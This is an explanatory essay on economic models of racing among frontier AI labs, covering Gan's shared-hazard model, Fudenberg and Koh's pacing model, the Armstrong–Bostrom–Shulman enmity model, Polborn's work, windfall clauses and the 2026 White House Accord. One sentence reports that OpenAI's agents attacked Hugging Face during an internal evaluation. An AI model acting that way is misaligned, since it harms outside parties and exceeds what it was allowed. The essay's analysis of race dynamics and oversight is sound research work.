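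Insurers are also withdrawing AI cover from the labs' customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Businesses that lose this cover must pay for an AI system's mistakes themselves, so they will probably want more reliable models. But the exclusions give them no new reason to care about harm to strangers that they aren't liable for.

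Being uninsured can make a lab more careful, up to the limit of what it owns, because it can't pass its losses to anyone else. But it also leaves the lab without an insurer to check its precautions. Trout argues that such checks would add little for small accidents and harm to customers, which markets and courts already discourage, and would add most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the labs would own together and that would charge each lab according to its risk.

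Nuclear power offers some support for this idea. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout writes that the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. AI changes faster than reactors did, so its risks are harder to estimate, and a mutual could also run out of money.

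The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and co-author Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Trout is more hopeful, but he expects lawmakers would have to require labs to buy catastrophe cover. Without that requirement, the largest companies could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, leaving no independent insurer to examine their safeguards.

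## The view that rivalry itself sets the pace

People who think rivalry sets the pace believe that a lab's owners, legal form and investors matter little once it has a competitor close behind. If the lab spends two more months on tests, its competitor uses those months to win over its customers, and somebody builds the dangerous system anyway. Insurers, courts and customers can make a lab pay for its own accidents, but they don't reduce what it loses by coming second. On this view, three labs with identical finances, all run by decent people who fear a catastrophe, would still go faster than any of them wants.

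If rivalry sets the pace, replacing a lab's founders or investors would hardly change its speed, while a rule that bound every lab would change it a lot. Economists published several mathematical models of this argument in 2026. None of them measures how fast the real labs are racing, but they show what must be true for the argument to hold. They also allow good motives more influence than the argument's supporters usually do.

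### From patent races to a shared catastrophe

The models build on work on patent races, in which several firms do research and the first to finish gets the patent. Each firm considers what it would gain by winning but not what the others would lose, so together they may spend more than the invention is worth. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work to around 1980, when economists modeled each firm as choosing its research spending once. In later models, including one that Fudenberg co-wrote in 1983, firms could watch each other and respond. A firm might overtake the leader, or give up because it was too far behind.

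A firm that loses an ordinary patent race loses the money it spent on research. In models of AI races, one firm's research can also ruin all the others, so firms have an added reason to slow down. That reason may not be enough when a rival might not slow down too.

### Three identical labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a group of identical labs. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and he used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the code. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

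Each lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute it spends on making its models more capable, and keeps to it throughout. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A higher research share brings the lab to the end of the period sooner, though not in proportion. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% increases the time needed from 18 months to only 22.1, because compute doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

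Running a capable model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more about safety at each stage but also spends longer at each one.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, which stands for commercial leadership. A lab tries to maximise

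chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (B + chance of winning × Π).

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by 2.5. Against two rivals level with each other, a lab would win 35% of the time with a one-month lead and 55% with a one-year lead, compared with a third of the time with no lead.

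### When a lab accepts one more month of delay

Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period). If V is 1%, that extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

A lab that delays by a month on its own gets only part of this benefit. It is one of N equally dangerous labs, so its delay lowers the hazard by V/N. Against that, it pays two costs:

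- It receives its money a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Gan uses 0.25%, or 3% a year.
- Its chance of winning falls from 1/N by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the lab's expected winnings, B + Π/N, gives κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs could end up with, Π/(Π + NB).

The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

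V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If the labs decided together, they would accept the month whenever V ≥ r. They would count the whole reduction in danger and ignore the prize, since one of them will win it no matter what speed they share.

In Gan's example, the prize is worth three times a lab's ordinary business (Π = 3B), so π is 3/(3 + N) and changes each time a lab joins. The common rule in the last row sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their total payoff.

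| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | V must reach | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, common rule | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A month of delay is worth more when the labs are moving fast, so they speed up until V reaches the level in the table. Of the 8.3% for three labs, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (the danger a lab's speed creates for others, which the lab doesn't count), and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

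The common rule nearly bans capability research. The labs still finish because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06% of it is three to four times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. A milder rule that could delay arrival by no more than a year would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

### Which assumptions produce these numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are hypothetical figures, not estimates of what the labs are doing. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the research share of 50%. He then chose κ so that three labs would race at that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs race this fast. It does show how strong the contest must be to make them do so, and how much a common rule would slow them.

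Nobody has measured κ, and its fitted value depends heavily on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. If the danger is lower, a weaker contest can explain the same speed. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a racing lab accepts a month of delay if V reaches 1.7%. The same formula then gives a κ of about 0.01, so a year's head start improves a lab's odds by about 12% instead of multiplying them by 2.5. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though he expects the risk during a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

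The 69 months also depend on how much safety researchers learn while they wait. If they learned nothing, a delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even labs that acted together wouldn't slow down. In the model, compute also doubles every six months whatever the labs do. In reality, labs pay for chips with revenue and investment that depend on better AI models, so a near-ban on research might slow the growth of compute and extend the period well beyond 69 months.

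The finding that additional labs make each one race harder comes from another assumption. In the main version, a fourth lab adds no danger of its own at a given research share. The same total is divided among four labs instead of three, so each controls less of it and has less reason to hold back. Gan also tries a version in which every lab carries a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the total for three labs. The condition becomes

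V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π,

which gives 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab's research share can now fall when a fourth joins, because a month's head start wins less of a prize that more labs are competing for. The overall chance of catastrophe still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. For the question of entry, that matters more than whether each lab becomes a little more careful.

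### Whether well-meaning labs would still race

Gan's labs care only about their own payoffs, so they differ somewhat from the decent people in the argument. He also examines labs that still want the prize but count the damage their research might do to other labs as their own loss. Each of these labs accepts a month of delay if V reaches 2.75%. They spend 3.1% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%.

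That is still far above the 6% under a common rule, so well-meaning labs do race. But they race much less than selfish ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that motives don't matter. Gan gets a bigger effect by removing the contest and leaving the labs selfish. Research then falls to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe to 12%. The contest and the labs' disregard for each other's losses multiply each other's effects, so the contest explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second. In the 25% scenario, the contest explains 44% on average, and the labs' disregard for each other's losses explains more.

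The same reasoning applies to people who also care about the rest of the world. If the founders of every lab mind a catastrophe M times as much as losing their own lab's value, V needs to reach only 1/M of the earlier level. With M = 33, that is 0.25%, and the labs choose the same speed as under the common rule. A founder who took millions of deaths seriously would surely have a higher M. Good motives could therefore have the same effect as a rule if people at every lab had them and acted on them. A founder who believes only she would use the lead well has a further reason to hurry, but Gan's model doesn't cover this case because the labs would have different goals.

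The argument is much stronger when only one lab is careful. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan's formula also gives each lab's expected payoff, here in units of B:

| What the labs do | Payoff of the lab that acts differently | Payoff of each other lab |
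|---|---|---|
| All three race | n/a | 0.48 |
| One slows to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three follow the common rule | n/a | 1.59 |
| One breaks the rule and races at 50% | 2.24 | 0.54 |

If one lab slows down alone, it loses about a fifth of its payoff, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its rivals' payoffs more than double. A rule that slowed every lab would more than triple each lab's payoff, but each lab would then gain by secretly breaking it. So a lab can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to slow down alone, and it would need monitoring once the rule exists. How much a lab wants the rule depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In the 25% scenario, the rule raises each lab's payoff only from 1.43 to about 1.71.

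### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Gan's model, each new lab gets its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among all the firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Each firm splits its portion between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A fixed pool suits an industry where chips are scarce, while Gan's approach suits one where each entrant brings in new money.

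When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −90, so it would rather win and expect −20. Dziuda likewise said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

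The example works only if staying out leaves the danger unchanged. A firm whose withdrawal lowered the chance of disaster from 30% to 5% would have an expected payoff of −15 if it stayed out, so it would withdraw. The leader of a small field may well be in that position, but the tenth firm probably isn't.

The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number, they make AGI more dangerous. So cutting every lab's supply of chips could make AGI more dangerous if there are few labs and safer if there are many.

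Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about how a single careful firm affects its rivals. In their model, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the prize, Π. With N labs, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize of three times B, which is what Gan assumes, so rivals don't respond. With four labs, the prize would have to exceed eight times B for rivals to slow down.

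The models also differ on whether greater danger eventually stops a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which players deploy AGI early despite a negative expected value. This region grows as the risk of catastrophe rises. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out an endless race. One likely reason for the difference is that their firms can pause and resume at any time and see what the other does, while the suicide region comes from real options theory, which deals with when to take a step that is hard to reverse.

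### Progress that rivals can't see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research and institutions advance steadily, at less than the firms' top speed. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety, but once either does, both could lose all their future profits in a disaster.

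Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 82% and cuts its rival's by 39%, that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and that money a year away is worth about 15% less. The yearly rate of disaster for a pair that has got ahead of safety then matters as follows:

- Below 5%, the firms race, because either could gain by abandoning a slower pace.
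- Between 5% and 30%, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 30%, pacing can last but endless racing can't, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, identical firms facing identical danger can end up at very different speeds, so rivalry alone doesn't determine the pace. If both expect a race, neither wants to slow first. If each expects the other to hold back only as long as it does, they can both hold back for purely selfish reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses as their own. Founders' motives can also matter by moving a pair of labs from the first range into the second.

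Pacing gets harder when firms can hide their progress. A lab's internal model may be months ahead of the one it sells, and rivals see the stronger model only when the lab releases it. If the hidden period lasts L years and safety advances at a fraction g of top speed, a cheating firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) years' work before anybody responds. In the example above, with a disaster rate of 10% a year, pacing survives if progress stays hidden for up to about 22 months. At 6% a year, the limit is less than five months. Labs that think the danger is modest therefore need to see much more of each other's work than labs that think it is serious.

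Outside evaluators working inside a lab could therefore check its precautions and also tell its rivals that it isn't secretly speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. Their model probably understates the case for such disclosure, because in it a hidden system does no harm until its release. Real systems can do harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

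Gan takes openness further and considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry forward. The contest and the hazard externality would disappear, and selfish labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is an ideal case, since a lab could regain its head start by publishing a few months late or keeping its best research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

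### The September calls and the White House Accord

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, and the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The labs could in theory have slowed down at any time, but their proposals depended on acting together and to some extent on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

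That is what one would expect from a lab facing the payoffs in the table above, though critics might call it hypocritical. The calls reveal little about anyone's motives, because a selfish lab that thought the race dangerous would ask for the same rule as a well-meaning one. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago News that a company may back limits on the whole industry partly because they would relieve it of the pressure to skimp on safety.

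The first agreement to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. By Gan's account, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
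- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast a company develops its models. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because it changes none of the terms in Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A higher safety share could still make the race safer, though by less than one might expect. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could spend, and taking the compute from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. Labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. A drop of 21 percentage points would still be worth having, even if it isn't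 what the September calls asked for.

The accord's auditors could also have helped in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, by showing each lab that the others weren't racing in secret. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals might not learn what the auditors found.

### Asking for a law

By the end of November, the calls for restraint had produced no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require audits, let the government block training or releases, and make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded with a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI could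 exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before each further step.

Amodei's proposal fits the models better because it includes someone who can punish a lab for breaking the rule. The OpenAI memo gave the government no particular role and named no consequences, according to *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of UA.News' report on the two statements. A lab that would gain 40% by breaking a common rule, as in Gan's scenario, has little reason to follow it if nobody enforces it.

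Anthropic slowed down somewhat without waiting for Congress. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. This is only weak evidence against the view that no lab will slow alone, because so short a delay loses a lab very little. In Gan's 75% scenario, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 31%. The lower chance and the later arrival together reduce its expected payoff by about 4%, but the lab gains about as much from the drop in danger. A racing lab has already sped up to the point where one more month makes almost no difference to it either way. A lab that held back alone for a year or more while its rivals pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence against the view.

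Opponents suspect that the labs want rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups. An editor at Semafor suggested that a slowdown would also suit the labs financially, since each new generation of models costs more to train. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, but his position fits his interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips.

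Competitors who privately agreed to slow down might also break competition law. OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal. Economists usually object to cartels because they raise prices or restrict output. Gan's common rule would instead move compute from research to customers, which could make today's models cheaper but delay better ones. He thinks regulators could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but his model doesn't include prices and can't show that such an agreement would be harmless.

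Sacks's suspicion and the safety argument can both be right. In Gan's main scenario, keeping out a fourth lab helps the public a little, by lowering the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 75%, and helps the existing labs a lot, by raising each one's payoff from 0.31 to 0.48. Amodei wrote that new rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he left regulators to decide where that line falls. A low threshold would make small companies that pose little danger pay for audits they don't need, while a high one could let a well-funded entrant get close to the leaders before any rule applied to it.

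## Whether a newcomer's motives matter or only its arrival

A rule that kept entrants away from the frontier would stop careful newcomers as well as careless ones. People who think rivalry alone sets the pace wouldn't mind, but people who trust committed founders would object that a newcomer that wants to keep AI safe does less harm than one that wants to get rich. Models of identical labs, like Gan's, can't settle the disagreement, because every lab in them has the same goals. The desire to win varies in two other models, but adding a competitor has opposite effects in the two.

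### Capability, safety and enmity

An early model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has

- a capability, c, which reflects its skill and resources;
- a safety level, s, which it chooses between 0 and 1, and which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster;
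- an enmity, e, between 0 and 1, which measures how much it minds another team's success.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves them all with 0. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

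Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. This matches the paper's result.

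With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would overtake, because its payoff would be 0.40 from overtaking and 0.36 from staying behind. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and his colleagues also average over all the leads that chance might produce. Their formula gives these chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

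| Teams | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.7 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 54% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 76% | 83% |

An extra team makes the race more dangerous because it is likely to narrow the gap between the leading teams. But the teams' attitudes can matter more than their number, since two teams that hate losing to each other are more dangerous than five that mind it less.

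A newcomer's motives can determine whether its arrival affects the leader's safety. All the teams in the paper have the same enmity, but the reasoning also works for a newcomer whose enmity differs. Each team behind the leader limits the leader's safety to that team's distance behind divided by its enmity, and the leader cannot exceed the lowest limit. Suppose the second team is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4, which gives a limit of 0.5, and a newcomer enters 0.3 behind. If the newcomer's enmity is also 0.4, its limit is 0.75 and the leader stays at 0.5. If its enmity is 1, its limit is 0.3 and the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3.

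The leader's own enmity doesn't appear in the formula. Whether the leader can be perfectly safe without losing the race depends on how hostile the next team is and how close behind, even if the leader is an idealist. A careful founder who hopes to make the race safer by winning it therefore needs a large lead or rivals who trust her.

The model exaggerates the value of small leads, because the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin. *Racing to the Precipice* also reports that the race gets more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody does. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who favour openness, but the firms in their model can respond to each other over time, while these teams choose once. *Uncertainty, Information,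 and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that openness has opposing effects, since countries compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

### Which motives produce enmity

A company that counts only its own money gets nothing from a rival's success, so its enmity is 1. But people run companies, and most of them would much rather lose a race than die. Suppose the earlier founder, who put her own loss from a disaster at $400 billion, is selfish and would gain another $20 billion if her lab won instead of a rival. Compared with a disaster, winning is worth $420 billion to her and losing safely is worth $400 billion, so her enmity is 20/420, or about 0.05. If she were 0.2 behind the leader, she wouldn't take risks to overtake it, and the leader could be fully safe.

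Suppose she is an idealist who expects the rival to use its AI to seize power, which she rates as a loss of $300 billion. The rival's success is then worth only $100 billion more to her than a disaster, and her enmity rises to 320/420, or 0.76. From the same position, she would force the leader's safety down to 0.26. An idealist who trusted the rival would have an enmity close to zero, lower than the selfish founder's. So a mission can make a founder either more or less willing to race, depending on what she thinks of her competitors.

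People who start a lab for safety reasons probably don't trust their competitors much. Trout argues that the key decision-makers at AI companies appear to believe sincerely that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. Anyone who believes that and distrusts the other contenders has high enmity, whether or not the belief is correct.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts a price on this distrust. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deploying costs I, a successful AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, and a disaster costs each player D. If a player thinks her own AGI would be safe with probability p and her rival's with probability q, the advantage of going first is

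pV − I + D(p − q).

If she thinks both are equally safe, the last term is zero. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect her decision, because she would suffer it whoever deployed. If she thinks she is safer, the last term is positive. The paper calls this term the saviour premium, the value she sees in keeping a less careful rival from deploying first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 40, D is 300 and p is 0.8. A player who thinks her rival is just as safe deploys first if AGI is worth at least 50. If she thinks the rival's chance of safety is 0.7, the premium is 30 and she deploys first if AGI is worth at least 12.5. If she then raises her estimate of a disaster's harm, D, from 300 to 400, she deploys first even if AGI is worth nothing. So among players who think they are safer than their rivals, those who expect a disaster to do the most harm have the most reason to deploy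 first.

But her rival may believe the same about her. If so, both deploy earlier than they would for money alone, even though at most one of them can be right. The paper cites public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning.

A hostile newcomer is dangerous only if it is also capable. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled countries that can use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country isn't very capable, the trailing country doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. By the same logic, a hostile newcomer with few chips and few researchers is less of a worry than one with enough of both to gamble on an unsafe system.

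### When the most reckless lab decides

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the model in which labs divide a fixed pool of resources, gives motives a different role in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this model, each lab chooses how loosely to restrain its AI. A looser AI is more powerful, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. That level is the same for every lab, so the overall danger depends only on the lab with the loosest restraints.

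If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a prize. Lab i has looseness x and wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (the sum of x^α over all the labs),

where α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful AI. Winning is worth v to a lab, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. A lab with a v of 0.1 thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

Labs with different values of v still end up equally reckless. A lab with tighter restraints than its rivals can loosen them to match the loosest lab. This improves its chance of winning and adds no danger, because the loosest lab already determines how dangerous the race is. Every lab therefore catches up. They stop only where even the lab that wants the prize most thinks that going further isn't worth the risk, so that lab's v decides how reckless they all are. (The labs can also get stuck at maximum recklessness,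 since restraint by one lab protects nobody if the others show none. Polborn concentrates on the safest outcome that can last.)

In his numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the looseness of the loosest lab. With N labs, it settles at

1 / (1 + N(N + v) / ((N − 1)αv)),

where v belongs to the most reckless lab. If α is 3, a newcomer has the following effect:

| Labs | Chance of catastrophe |
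|---|---|
| Two labs, both with v = 0.1 | 6.7% |
| A third joins with v = 0.05 | 6.1% |
| A third joins with v = 0.1 | 6.1% |
| A third joins with v = 0.2 | 11.1% |

In this model, a newcomer that cares half as much about winning as the other labs helps no more than one that cares equally, so a careful founder can't make the race careful by joining it. A newcomer that cares twice as much raises the danger by about two thirds.

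The small drop from 6.7% to 6.1% contradicts both Armstrong and his colleagues and the usual economics of pollution, where more polluters mean more pollution. Polborn attributes this to extra rivals reducing what a lab gains from being slightly more reckless. Loosening restraints by 1% raises a lab's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points when there are two labs, but by only 0.27 when there are ten. The lab's own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes, because death is just as bad for a player however many others die.

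Several assumptions produce this reversal:

- All the labs face the same unknown limit, so another lab brings no danger of its own, as it would if each could fail in its own way.
- The labs are equally capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a newcomer does harm by narrowing the leader's lead, but here nobody has a lead to lose.
- Winning is worth less than survival, so v is below 1. Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse an even gamble between winning the prize and a catastrophe.
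- The advantage of a more powerful AI isn't overwhelming. If α is high enough, every lab goes to the limit, however many there are.

Under Polborn's formula, another competitor makes the race slightly safer if the labs' leaders fear for their lives, but slightly more dangerous if they think only of the company's value. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth three times a lab's ordinary business, and a catastrophe destroys that business, so v is 3 for a company that cares only about money. The formula then gives a 47% chance of catastrophe with two labs and 50% with three.

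Polborn's figures for large numbers of labs are also too optimistic, because his formula accounts only for whether a lab would gain by loosening its restraints a little. With an α of 30 and a v of 0.1, it gives a 42% risk of catastrophe for two labs and 21% for ten. But the ten labs wouldn't stay at 21%, because one of them could loosen its restraints by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while the risk of catastrophe would rise only to 23%. The safest level of restraint at which none of the ten would gain by breaking away carries a risk of about 34%. Extra labs still reduce the danger in this example, but by much less than the formula implies.

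Careful labs would also have more room to differ from their rivals if making AI more powerful cost money. Polborn notes that a lab that values the prize much less than its rivals might then choose to stay behind them. Frontier models cost billions of dollars to train, so this assumption seems closer to the real industry.

### Sharing the prize

If the desire to win is the problem, governments or the labs could change what the winner gets. A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly so that more people would benefit from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the Armstrong model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

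The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, d, measures how little a company values those donations. If d is 0, the company values them as highly as money it keeps, and if d is 1, they are worth nothing to it. Because winners and losers both value the donations, they have less to fight over, and the enmity that matters for safety falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Without the clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 over a rival with an enmity of 1 has a safety of 0.2. If d is 0.2 and the companies promise half of the prize, enmity falls to 0.56 and the leader's safety rises to 0.36. If they promise five sixths, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.2 to 0.83, even though it gives away most of what it wins, because it no longer faces an 80% chance of disaster.

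If d is 1, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and enmity does not change, however much the companies promise. A company that cares only about the money it keeps would race just as hard for a sixth of the prize, because its rivals would get nothing either way. So a windfall clause that pays charities works only on companies with some motive besides profit.

Paying the losing labs would encourage profit-seekers to wait too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser gets a share of the value of AGI. With the earlier numbers and two equally safe players, each deploys once AGI is worth 50, although waiting until it is worth 200 would be best for the two together. Giving the loser 37.5% of the value makes both wait until then. With an equal split, neither has any reason to be first. But neither split would do much to reassure an idealist who fears what her rival would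 do with control of the technology, because she would want a say in how the winner uses it.

Companies might have good reason to join. In an example with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that both would gain by promising the whole prize, as long as d is no more than about 0.4. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. But the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. OpenAI made a similar promise on its own when it capped profits, and later investors' demands led it to drop the cap.

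Entry creates another difficulty, because Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. This condition is meant to reassure companies that they won't be the only ones giving, but a single newcomer that refused to sign would release all the others from their promises.

### How to tell motives from numbers

Based on the models, the most direct way to separate the effect of a newcomer's motives from that of its arrival would be to compare how existing labs react when a profit-seeking newcomer and a mission-driven one come equally close to the lead. If only arrival matters, the existing labs should shorten their tests or bring forward their releases by about the same amount in both cases. The newcomers must be equally close because a weak profit-seeker might have less effect than a strong idealist for reasons unrelated to motive.

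Following one lab as its position changes would avoid comparing different founders. If position matters most, a lab that takes its time when it is ahead will cut corners when it falls behind, even with the same people in charge. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. In one of its statistical analyses, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted a player's own unsafe choice about four times as strongly as the player's first move did. The first move is a rough sign of temperament, since the player hadn't yet seen what the rival would do. But players in an experiment don't have a founder's reasons for entering the race, so this shows more about the effect of rivalry than about how well a real mission would withstand it.

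A saviour premium would be easier to detect after bad news about safety. When a lab learns that AI is more dangerous than it thought, a leader who mainly wants to survive and get rich has a reason to slow down, while one who thinks only her lab can be trusted may speed up, especially if the news is an accident at a rival. Both might sound equally worried in public, so the evidence would have to come from their release dates and orders for computing power.

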